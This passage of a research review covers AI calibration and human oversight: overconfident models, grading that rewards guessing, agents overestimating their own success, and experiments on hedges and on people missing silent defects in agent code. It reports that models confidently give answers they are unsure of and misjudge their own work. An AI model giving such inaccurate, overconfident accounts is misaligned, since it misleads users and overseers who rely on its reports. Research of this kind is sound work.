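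ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. The two leaders' scores are identical to three decimal places, so that comparison shows little. Flash-Lite is better evidence that calibration doesn't improve automatically with each release, because it is newer than the Gemini 2.5 models that beat it. Its figures clustered near 25% or between 80% and 100%, while those of Opus 4.6 covered the whole range and rose with the share of right answers.

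Models do much worse at judging whether they can solve a problem that nobody has solved. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. It gave itself an average chance of 61.7% but resolved 10.3%. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351. Stating 10.3% for every conjecture would have scored about 0.09.

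Choosing problems this way favours overestimates, because a conjecture that the model wrongly rates as easy gets onto the list. A calibrated model would still have resolved more than half of its list. Users make a similar selection when they delegate whatever tasks a model predicts it can do.

Overconfidence is common on more ordinary questions too. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, leading models routinely stated 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all of its answers in that range, so its stated confidence gives users little help in telling which answers to trust. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence varied more.

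### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues think models guess partly because of how developers test them. Pretraining makes some false answers inevitable, since a model cannot infer a one-off fact from a pattern. They calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". But most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

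On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. A developer who wanted the highest accuracy would therefore choose o4-mini, and would also reject the consistency check, even though it removed most of GPT-5's errors.

Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a chosen confidence threshold, and give 0 for "I don't know". A model with a chance p of being right can then expect a score for answering of

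p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Answering raises the expected score when p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) is more than zero, where p is the chance of being right and t is the confidence threshold. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and the pt terms cancel to leave p > t. Ordinary grading sets t to 0, so any answer with a chance of being right raises the expected score. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 75% means 3, and 90% means 9. A penalty of 9 suits a user for whom a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good.

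Human exams have long penalized wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the instructions, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't. They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With a penalty of 1, stating it in the instructions raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18, and adding the consistency check raised it to 0.30. The models adjusted to the penalties, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

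This shows that ordinary accuracy scores penalize abstaining, a useful safeguard, but not how much of today's guessing comes from developers optimizing for those scores. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that new scoring rules change training directly only where developers also train on the benchmark. Elsewhere they act indirectly, by influencing which models and methods developers keep. Users also rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers, so a model that abstains well when told the penalty for errors might still guess in everyday use.

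### Has the new scoring changed anything?

Some testers and developers now penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which cited Kalai's argument at the launch. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, and the overall score runs from −100 to 100. Models are told to answer only if confident, but they aren't told the penalty. At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 4.8.

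Scores have since risen sharply. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 67. It answers 79% of questions correctly, which, given that score, means it gets about 12% wrong.

Most of that gain comes from more correct answers rather than less guessing. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The published scores imply a rate of more than half for Fable 5.2, compared with about 49% for Opus 4.1 a year earlier, on easier questions. *Behold Mythos!* reported the same pattern for Claude Fable 5, which had the highest overall score but ranked 15th at avoiding hallucination.

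A penalty of 1 also encourages any guess that is more likely right than wrong. If Fable 5.2 gave the same answers under a penalty of 9, its score would be about −29, lower than if it had refused every question. A model's high score on this benchmark therefore doesn't mean that someone with a lot to lose can skip checking its answers.

Other models now hallucinate much less. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a hallucination rate of 91% for Gemini 3 Flash, while two versions of Gemini 4 now have a rate of 4%. The next lowest rate, 8%, belongs to a tiny model, LFM3-1.7B. The rate alone can mislead, because a model can lower it by refusing questions it could have answered. Still, Gemini 4's result shows that a leading developer can largely stop a model from hallucinating on factual questions, although nobody has shown that the new scoring caused the change.

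Anthropic now reports a net score for its models, which adds 1 for each right answer and subtracts 1 for each wrong one, but its newer models don't always guess less. Anthropic found that when answering factual questions without access to sources, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Many benchmarks still give no credit for abstaining. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* lists four long-standing ones, including MMLU.

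### Can agents predict their own success?

An agent's confidence could help a person decide whether to delegate a task, when to step in and whether to accept the result. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) tested all three uses on 100 difficult programming tasks. One agent tried to fix each problem, and other agents built on the same model estimated its chance of success. Some saw only the task and the existing code, some saw part of the run, and some reviewed the finished change. Another group also reviewed the change but was told to look for bugs before estimating.

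| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average prediction before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average prediction after an ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average prediction after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the run | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after an ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
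| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Every average prediction in the table is far too high, and the AUROC scores are close to chance. Seeing the finished work did not help. In one case, an agent that had seen only the task gave a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk, a technical name that would be hard to find without outside documentation. The reviewer, which saw plausible code, gave 82%, but the change failed. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that reviewers shown a finished solution focus on how reasonable it looks rather than how hard the task was. With only 100 tasks, though, the differences in AUROC between the methods could be due to chance.

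Predictions made during a run can become better calibrated without getting better at distinguishing successes from failures. Between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through, the average predicted chance of success for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58% to 17%. The gap between the average prediction and the actual success rate shrank from 31 points to 10, but confidence fell about as much on runs that succeeded as on those that failed.

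Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend on an easier set of programming tasks. They asked agents for a new estimate after every action, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. The two studies used different tasks, models and methods. Kaddour's team had agents assess a run rather than revise an estimate as they worked. In both studies, the predictions did not reliably become more informative as a run progressed.

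Barkan and colleagues also tested how overconfidence affects decisions. They offered models nine programming contracts in sequence, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, chosen so that accepting all of them would earn nothing on average. The models' choices made sense given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half and began to make money. It had become more selective, but no better at telling which contracts it could complete. Being more selective was enough because its estimates were already somewhat better than chance.

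These models are several releases old, and more capable successors may appear better calibrated even if they are no better at assessing themselves. If Gemini's success rate on such tasks rose from 22% to 77%, an average prediction of 77% would match it. To find the failures, a user would still need predictions that discriminate between the tasks the model completes and those it fails.

### Does a separate review help?

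Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. Ordinary reviewers gave 72% of the failed changes at least a 70% chance of being right, while reviewers told to look for bugs did so for 45%. Looking for bugs raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52, which is cheap compared with a person's time.

For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the bug hunt lowered confidence in good and bad changes almost equally. Kaddour and colleagues cut the ECE of the ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01 by rescaling the confidence figures with a simple formula. The reviewer then resembled Model A, because its figures were right on average but of little use for judging any particular change. For Gemini and Claude, the bug hunt lowered confidence more on failed changes than on successful ones. That would help a user choose what to check, but again the difference could be due to chance.

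The experiment also limited what a review could achieve, because the reviewers could read the code but not run it. A reviewer that can write and run its own tests has evidence that these reviewers lacked.

Agreement between different companies' models isn't a safe substitute. Before the runs, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. They agreed because they were all overconfident. After the bug hunt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those predictions were right.

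### Confidence in each step

Another approach is to ask an agent how confident it is in each step and combine the figures. Suppose a task has 50 steps that must all be right, and the agent reports 99% confidence in each. If errors are independent, the estimated chance of completing the whole task correctly is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. But if the agent's true chance of getting each step right is 97%, it will complete the task correctly only about 22% of the time. Overestimating each step by two points, which few people would notice in a single step, therefore overestimates the whole task by almost 40 points.

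Errors are rarely independent, so even perfectly calibrated confidence in each step doesn't determine how likely the whole run is to succeed. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right could be anywhere from 50% to 99%. It is 50% if every failed run contains exactly one error, and 99% if all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs. Agents can also notice and repair mistakes, which makes success more likely than the figures for the separate steps suggest.

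Step-by-step confidence also doesn't account for necessary steps that the agent never took. In one of Kaddour's tasks, an agent had to make a library website return a missing identifier. The agent correctly added the identifier to the list of data to fetch, but the change failed. An ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer had noticed that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out of the final response, and gave it 25%.

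*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) compared step-by-step confidence with final results for small Qwen2.5 agents doing simulated household tasks. Over all steps, confidence distinguished easy tasks from hard ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88. It was much worse at predicting which runs of the same task would succeed, with an AUROC of about 0.65, and no better than chance at the first step. The number of steps already taken was a better predictor, at 0.68 to 0.75, presumably because long runs usually fail.

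## What do people do when a model says it is unsure?

A confidence signal helps only if it changes what the user does with the answer. An assistant can express doubt with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", and developers can add signals such as disclaimers, highlighted words and links to sources. Most experiments on these signals used models from 2022 to 2024 and showed people as many wrong answers as right ones. Their accuracy figures therefore don't describe current assistants, but the experiments are still evidence about how people respond.

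### Hedged medical answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers, four right and four wrong, that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and presented as coming from a fictional search engine. One of these three groups saw no hedges. In another, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In the last, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". Everyone could search the web.

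| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with impersonal hedges | AI with first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer same as the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.66 |
| Final answer right | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Right when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 40.1% | 47.8% |

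First-person hedges reduced people's confidence and their agreement with the AI, and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these could have been due to chance. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw first-person hedges still did much worse than people who had no AI. People without AI used a web search for about 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for people who saw unhedged AI answers.

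People without AI did best overall because the AI was right only half the time. Unhedged answers raised accuracy by 10.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 31.7 when it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a better AI, it would have to be right about 75% of the time to improve their overall accuracy. With first-person hedges, that threshold would fall to about 58%.

Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges helped because people trusted this system too much and could look for answers elsewhere. In the group that saw first-person hedges, people reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

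First-person hedges also seem to have made people warier of answers that had no hedge. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. When the AI was wrong in the impersonal group, people were right 32.8% of the time without a hedge and 48.0% with one. These comparisons are exploratory, but if they hold up, impersonal hedges suit a developer who knows which answers are doubtful, because they change how people treat those answers without affecting how they treat the rest.

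### Why a hedge has to discriminate

Random hedges would help much less if people already trusted the system about the right amount. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and its user can only accept or reject each one.

| Signal | Answers accepted | Right answers among them | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 (80%) | 0 |
| A warning on every answer, after which the user accepts 70% at random | 70 | 56 (80%) | 24 |
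| Hedges on 25 random answers, which the user rejects | 75 | 60 (80%) | 20 |
| Hedges on 25 answers, 15 of them wrong, which the user rejects | 75 | 70 (93%) | 10 |

The blanket warning reduces the number of wrong answers the user accepts from 20 to 14, which would count as less over-reliance in an experiment. But the user also rejects 24 correct answers, and the answers they do accept are no more likely to be right than before. With selective hedges, the user accepts only five wrong answers and rejects fewer correct ones.

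The selective hedges in this example have an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The agents in the previous section scored much lower when they predicted their own success on programming tasks.

The example also assumes that the user rejects every hedged answer. In Kim and colleagues' impersonal group, people agreed with 70.9% of hedged answers and 84.7% of unhedged ones. If the user in the example accepted answers at those rates, only 82% of the accepted answers would be right, barely more than with no hedges. People might respond more strongly to hedges that had proved informative, but the participants never found out which answers were wrong.

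### What models know and what users think they know

When an assistant doesn't hedge, users have to judge its answers by how they read. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these judgements with the models' confidence, calculated from token probabilities. The 301 participants each saw 40 answers and, for every answer, estimated the chance that it was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

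With the models' ordinary explanations, people's estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than chance. The models' token probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. The explanations therefore left out some of the information in the token probabilities about which answers were doubtful.

People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were right only about half the time. People would probably overestimate a model's accuracy less on an ordinary mix of questions.

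In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, and the shortest gave only the answer and the confidence level, in about nine words. The opening phrases strongly affected how likely people thought an answer was to be right. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones: the average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest.

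Steyvers and colleagues simulated an assistant whose wording matches the model's confidence by keeping only the judgements where the two happened to match. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But no participant used an assistant whose wording always matched its confidence. People who did might learn to pay more attention to the wording, or might stop noticing it.

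Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but had nothing better to replace it with. In the medical experiment, where people could search the web, hedges raised their accuracy. Expressed doubt is therefore most useful to someone who can check the answer, ask somebody else or put off the decision.

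### Disclaimers, highlighting and missing answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three other ways of making people more careful. In their study, 400 people answered two logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. They answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers controlled how good the advice was.

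One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw red and pink highlighting on words that GPT-4o had given a low probability. The fourth saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so participants had to work it out. For the logic questions, the table shows how often people adopted advice that differed from their first answer.

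| | Adopted right advice | Adopted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and unstated answers led people to follow wrong advice less often. People also seemed to follow right advice less often, though that drop could have been due to chance. Only the disclaimer improved the ratio of right advice followed to wrong advice followed by more than chance would easily explain. This is surprising because the same disclaimer appeared under every piece of advice, so it gave no clue about which to doubt. But unlike the user in the made-up example, who rejected answers at random, these participants could respond to the disclaimer by rereading the argument, and a careful reader could work out the answers.

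However, the result is fragile. Bo and colleagues didn't correct for making many comparisons, and the disclaimer didn't improve the ratio on the jar task. Final accuracy didn't differ reliably between the groups on either task.

In the jar task, the fourth group's advice left out the last step of the calculation, and many people didn't bother to do that step. The share who moved their estimate at all toward helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%. Requiring extra effort can therefore make people rely too little on good advice.

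More detailed uncertainty signals don't necessarily make people more careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions like those in the hedging experiment, with answers from GPT-4o mini. Some participants saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, others a score for each step of the reasoning, and others shading on uncertain words. Shading made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step made people less likely to search the web or open the links, as if the scores were a substitute for checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

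Shading a few words may make the unshaded ones look reliable. The shading also reflects token probabilities, which measure how likely the wording is rather than whether it is true. The single score, which is closest to a hedge, made people less confident in their own answers without making them agree with the AI more often. This later experiment supports the finding that expressed uncertainty lowers confidence, but it doesn't replicate the gain in accuracy.

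Warnings about particular risks may have more effect than a general disclaimer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) measured how comfortable people were relying on language models for health, compared with searching the web. People who read more specific messages about the risks were generally less comfortable with the models than people who read a generic disclaimer. The difference was largest for medical questions. For emotional companionship, people preferred the model whichever message they had read. Because the experiment measured comfort, it doesn't show whether the messages would help people reject wrong answers.

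### Explanations and sources

Assistants usually explain their answers, and many now link to sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested both features on 308 people. Each participant answered eight obscure factual questions with help from a fictional assistant, Theta, whose answers were right half the time. The researchers wrote Theta's responses using ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity.

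| Theta's response | People agreed when Theta was right | People agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted answers given without explanations or sources more often when the answers were wrong than when they were right, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

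For a good model, sources with an explanation may be better than sources alone. Adding an explanation to the sources raised users' accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. By these figures, the explanation improves a user's overall accuracy if the assistant is right more than about 57% of the time. It would still lower accuracy on the types of question where the assistant is usually wrong.

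Participants clicked on at least one source in about a quarter of the cases where Theta provided them, and 189 of the 308 never clicked on any. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway.

Theta's sources were real and relevant, but an assistant's references sometimes aren't, and unchecked references can make a wrong answer more convincing. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), people tend to trust answers with references even when the references are fabricated, and trust them less once they check.

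Hedges may prompt people to open sources. In a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, participants checked 70% of citations when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% when it didn't. The study had only six participants, so its result is too weak to rely on without a larger experiment.

Some explanations contain evidence against their own answers. Theta wrongly said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put about half of them there. People agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent with the answer, and 69.7% when it contradicted the answer. Most people still missed or ignored the contradiction, although the text was short and needed no special knowledge. Only three of the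 twelve wrong answers had contradictory explanations, so the difference may partly reflect those particular questions.

### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

In all of these experiments, people had to give an answer or a rating, but outside the laboratory they can also say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on how AI advice affects that choice.

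Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could skip any of them. The researchers chose details that people would rarely have described online, so that a model trained mostly on text would tend to make something up. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for skipping.

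| Experiment | Money at stake? | Unanswered without AI | Unanswered with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: prepared AI answers, on request | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2: prepared AI answers, on request | No | 17% | 1% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3: as in 2, with a reminder of the stakes at each question | No | 32% | 2% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answers shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
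| | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people with AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, and people without it answered 27.5% correctly. So the advice must have replaced some answers that people would have got right, as well as some blanks. Average confidence, measured only in the second experiment, was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without.

People were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. They asked for advice less often and got more answers right when advice was available, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. In the second experiment, participants with money at stake lost an average of about 6.4 cents per question with AI and 1.3 cents without it. Anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

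The choice of questions rules out the possibility that people stopped saying "I don't know" because the AI had given them the right answer. Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that the change can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants didn't know that the tool was unreliable on these questions, and many had probably had good experiences with other assistants. In the paid condition, people with AI were on average about 74% confident in their answers. Someone that confident should answer when a right answer earns as much as a wrong one costs, so their mistake was being too confident rather than choosing to answer.

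The experiments also don't measure how much harm AI advice does in ordinary use, where it is right much more often. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed a question about which vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they frequently got the other questions right. With a dependable assistant, people would be right to say "I don't know" less often. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers drop as much when the advice is usually correct.

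In these experiments, when a model guessed instead of abstaining, its users stopped abstaining too, even if they hadn't asked for its advice. Hedged advice might restore some of their caution, but the experiments didn't test it.

### Should assistants express doubt routinely?

The case for expressing doubt is that people judge answers poorly from the text alone, while models often have better information about which answers are doubtful. A model can easily put that information into words, and Steyvers and colleagues found that such words strongly affect what people believe. But if an assistant hedges often, its users may start to ignore what it says or stop using it.

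Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore repeated warnings. Their participants saw a disclaimer at most four times, and participants in the medical experiment saw four hedges, so neither study shows what would happen after months of use.

Habituation is likely to get worse as models improve. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model hedges on three-quarters of its wrong answers and one-eighth of its right ones. If it is right 80% of the time, 60% of its hedged answers are wrong. If it is right 98% of the time, only 11% are, and a user could easily conclude that the hedges mean nothing. But with the costs used earlier, a $30 check would still prevent an expected loss of about $175 on a hedged answer, compared with about $9 on an unhedged one.

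Hedges can lead people to reject right answers as well as wrong ones. In the impersonal group of the medical experiment, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong. If accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are equally harmful, such a hedge helps only when the answer has more than about a 43% chance of being wrong. Developers should have the model hedge at a lower chance of error where accepting a wrong answer is more harmful, or where users can easily check the answer instead of rejecting it. Routine hedging would probably do more harm than good on everyday questions that a good model rarely gets wrong.

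People interpret the same hedging phrase differently, which can affect whether they should check an answer. Suppose an uncaught error costs $200 instead of $2,000, so a $30 check is worthwhile only if the answer's chance of being right is below about 81%. A user who takes "fairly sure" to mean 70% should check, but one who takes it to mean 90% shouldn't. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a tool that converts hedging phrases into confidence scores, based on how people rated them. Developers could use it to pick phrases that match a model's confidence on average, though individual users would still interpret them differently. Models also use such phrases inconsistently. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) found that the doubt models express varies greatly with the conversation and the subject.

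People can also disagree about why an assistant is hedging. Of the 186 people who saw hedges in the medical experiment, 102 thought the system could not answer the question properly. A few thought it was avoiding liability or following a rule against medical advice, and neither would be a reason to doubt that particular answer. A percentage is more precise than a hedge, but Kim and colleagues point out that people, including experts, often misunderstand numerical probabilities.

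People tend to prefer systems that sound confident. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges lowered people's wish to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. In the experiment with logic questions and jars, people who saw highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than those who saw plain advice. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences has already made explanations too convincing, because people prefer longer and more detailed ones. A developer whose assistant hedges could lose customers to a competitor whose assistant doesn't.

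Some kinds of hedge may not make people less willing to use a system. Impersonal hedges didn't reduce people's wish to use the medical system, which averaged 3.36. In a 2025 study based on the word game Codenames, Xu, Song and Lee found that expressing medium uncertainty did better than expressing high or low uncertainty on every measure, whether or not the AI was accurate. An assistant that expressed medium uncertainty about everything might therefore please its users, but its hedges wouldn't help them decide which answers to check.

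The experiments support occasional hedges more than routine ones. A developer could reserve hedges for answers that are unusually likely to be wrong and say in each hedge what to check, such as a date or a dose. No participant used such an assistant long enough to learn whether its hedges were worth heeding.

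## How well do people catch an agent's mistakes?

People have to find a model's errors themselves when neither the model nor its hedges indicate which work is wrong. With an agent, that means checking finished work, such as software, or deciding during a run whether to allow its next action. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where researchers can determine whether the work was correct. The hardest mistakes to catch are *silent defects*, which are errors in finished work that cause no failed test or other visible sign.

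### Code that passes its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave six short tasks and a coding agent to 36 people who knew at least basic Python. For each task, the agent wrote a function, which participants could read, edit, run on their own inputs or discuss with the agent. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the built-in tests, and a comment explained what had gone wrong. In the remaining two it passed the tests but had a silent defect. The instructions warned all participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

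Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%.

| What the function had to do | What the agent's code got wrong | Defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times in each room | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Left people off the list for every class after their first | 3 of 12 |
| Show each machine's current status | Kept the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
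| Build a waiting list | Used the request listed first instead of the earliest one | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags, ignoring capital letters | Separated them again when sorting | 6 of 12 |
| Total each member's charges and refunds | Ignored the refunds | 9 of 12 |

In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), participants rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence also varied little with task difficulty. It averaged 4.1 for the room timetable, which one person in twelve fixed, and 4.5 for the refunds, which nine in twelve fixed.

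People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the one they caught. But participants gave these ratings after finishing, and finding a bug probably makes people feel thorough. They also spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 where they missed it), but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

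Few of the misses came from not checking at all. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests. In 23 of those, the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the example from the instructions or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40, participants tested a risk specific to the task, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the defect. Participants understood the evidence in 30 cases and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed two more defects without such a test.

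In the refund task, a participant could run a sensible test and still miss the error. The code handled cancelled charges correctly, so testing one would not have revealed the problem. A charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it immediately, because the total should be zero. But to choose that test, a participant had to suspect that the code might handle refunds incorrectly.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so practice at delegating doesn't seem to teach people what to test. But the study had only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, and participants rated their own skill.

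*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) found a similar weakness in a larger experiment. In it, 86 Python programmers judged whether LLM-generated assertions, statements in a program about what should be true at a given point, were correct. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations did not help overall.

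Delegating is worth less when people catch fewer mistakes. In the earlier cost example, delegating the weaker type of task and checking the result cost $70 on average when the check found 80% of errors. If the check finds only 39%, the average cost rises to $152. Checking still saves more than it costs, but anyone who could do the task alone for $100 would now do better not to delegate it.

The 39% detection rate comes from six planted defects, and a different six could have given a very different figure. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. People who know a codebase and have to maintain it might do better. But four of every six tasks began with faulty code, which gave participants far more reason for suspicion than a good agent gives in ordinary work.

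### After a visible failure

People might be more careful with a task right after they see the agent fail. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. This fits a long-standing finding that people monitor automation less closely when it has been working well.

However, the 9% comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If the warning had simply worn off, detection should have returned to about 39%, the rate for participants who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure, but it fell far below that. The gap remained after an adjustment for task difficulty. But the paper also reports a 40% success rate for all 35 defects that followed a visible failure, which means 14 successes, while the two groups add up to 13. If the missing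 success belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles from 9% to 18%.

Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before the feedback and 51% after it. They were no more likely to go beyond the required tests, but they recognized the defect more often. Practice could explain some of the improvement, and so could suspicion of the experiment. One participant concluded that the questions might contain a trap. Average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

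### Approving one action at a time

Agents can also ask for approval during a run, before they delete a file or execute a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people use these prompts in the company's coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

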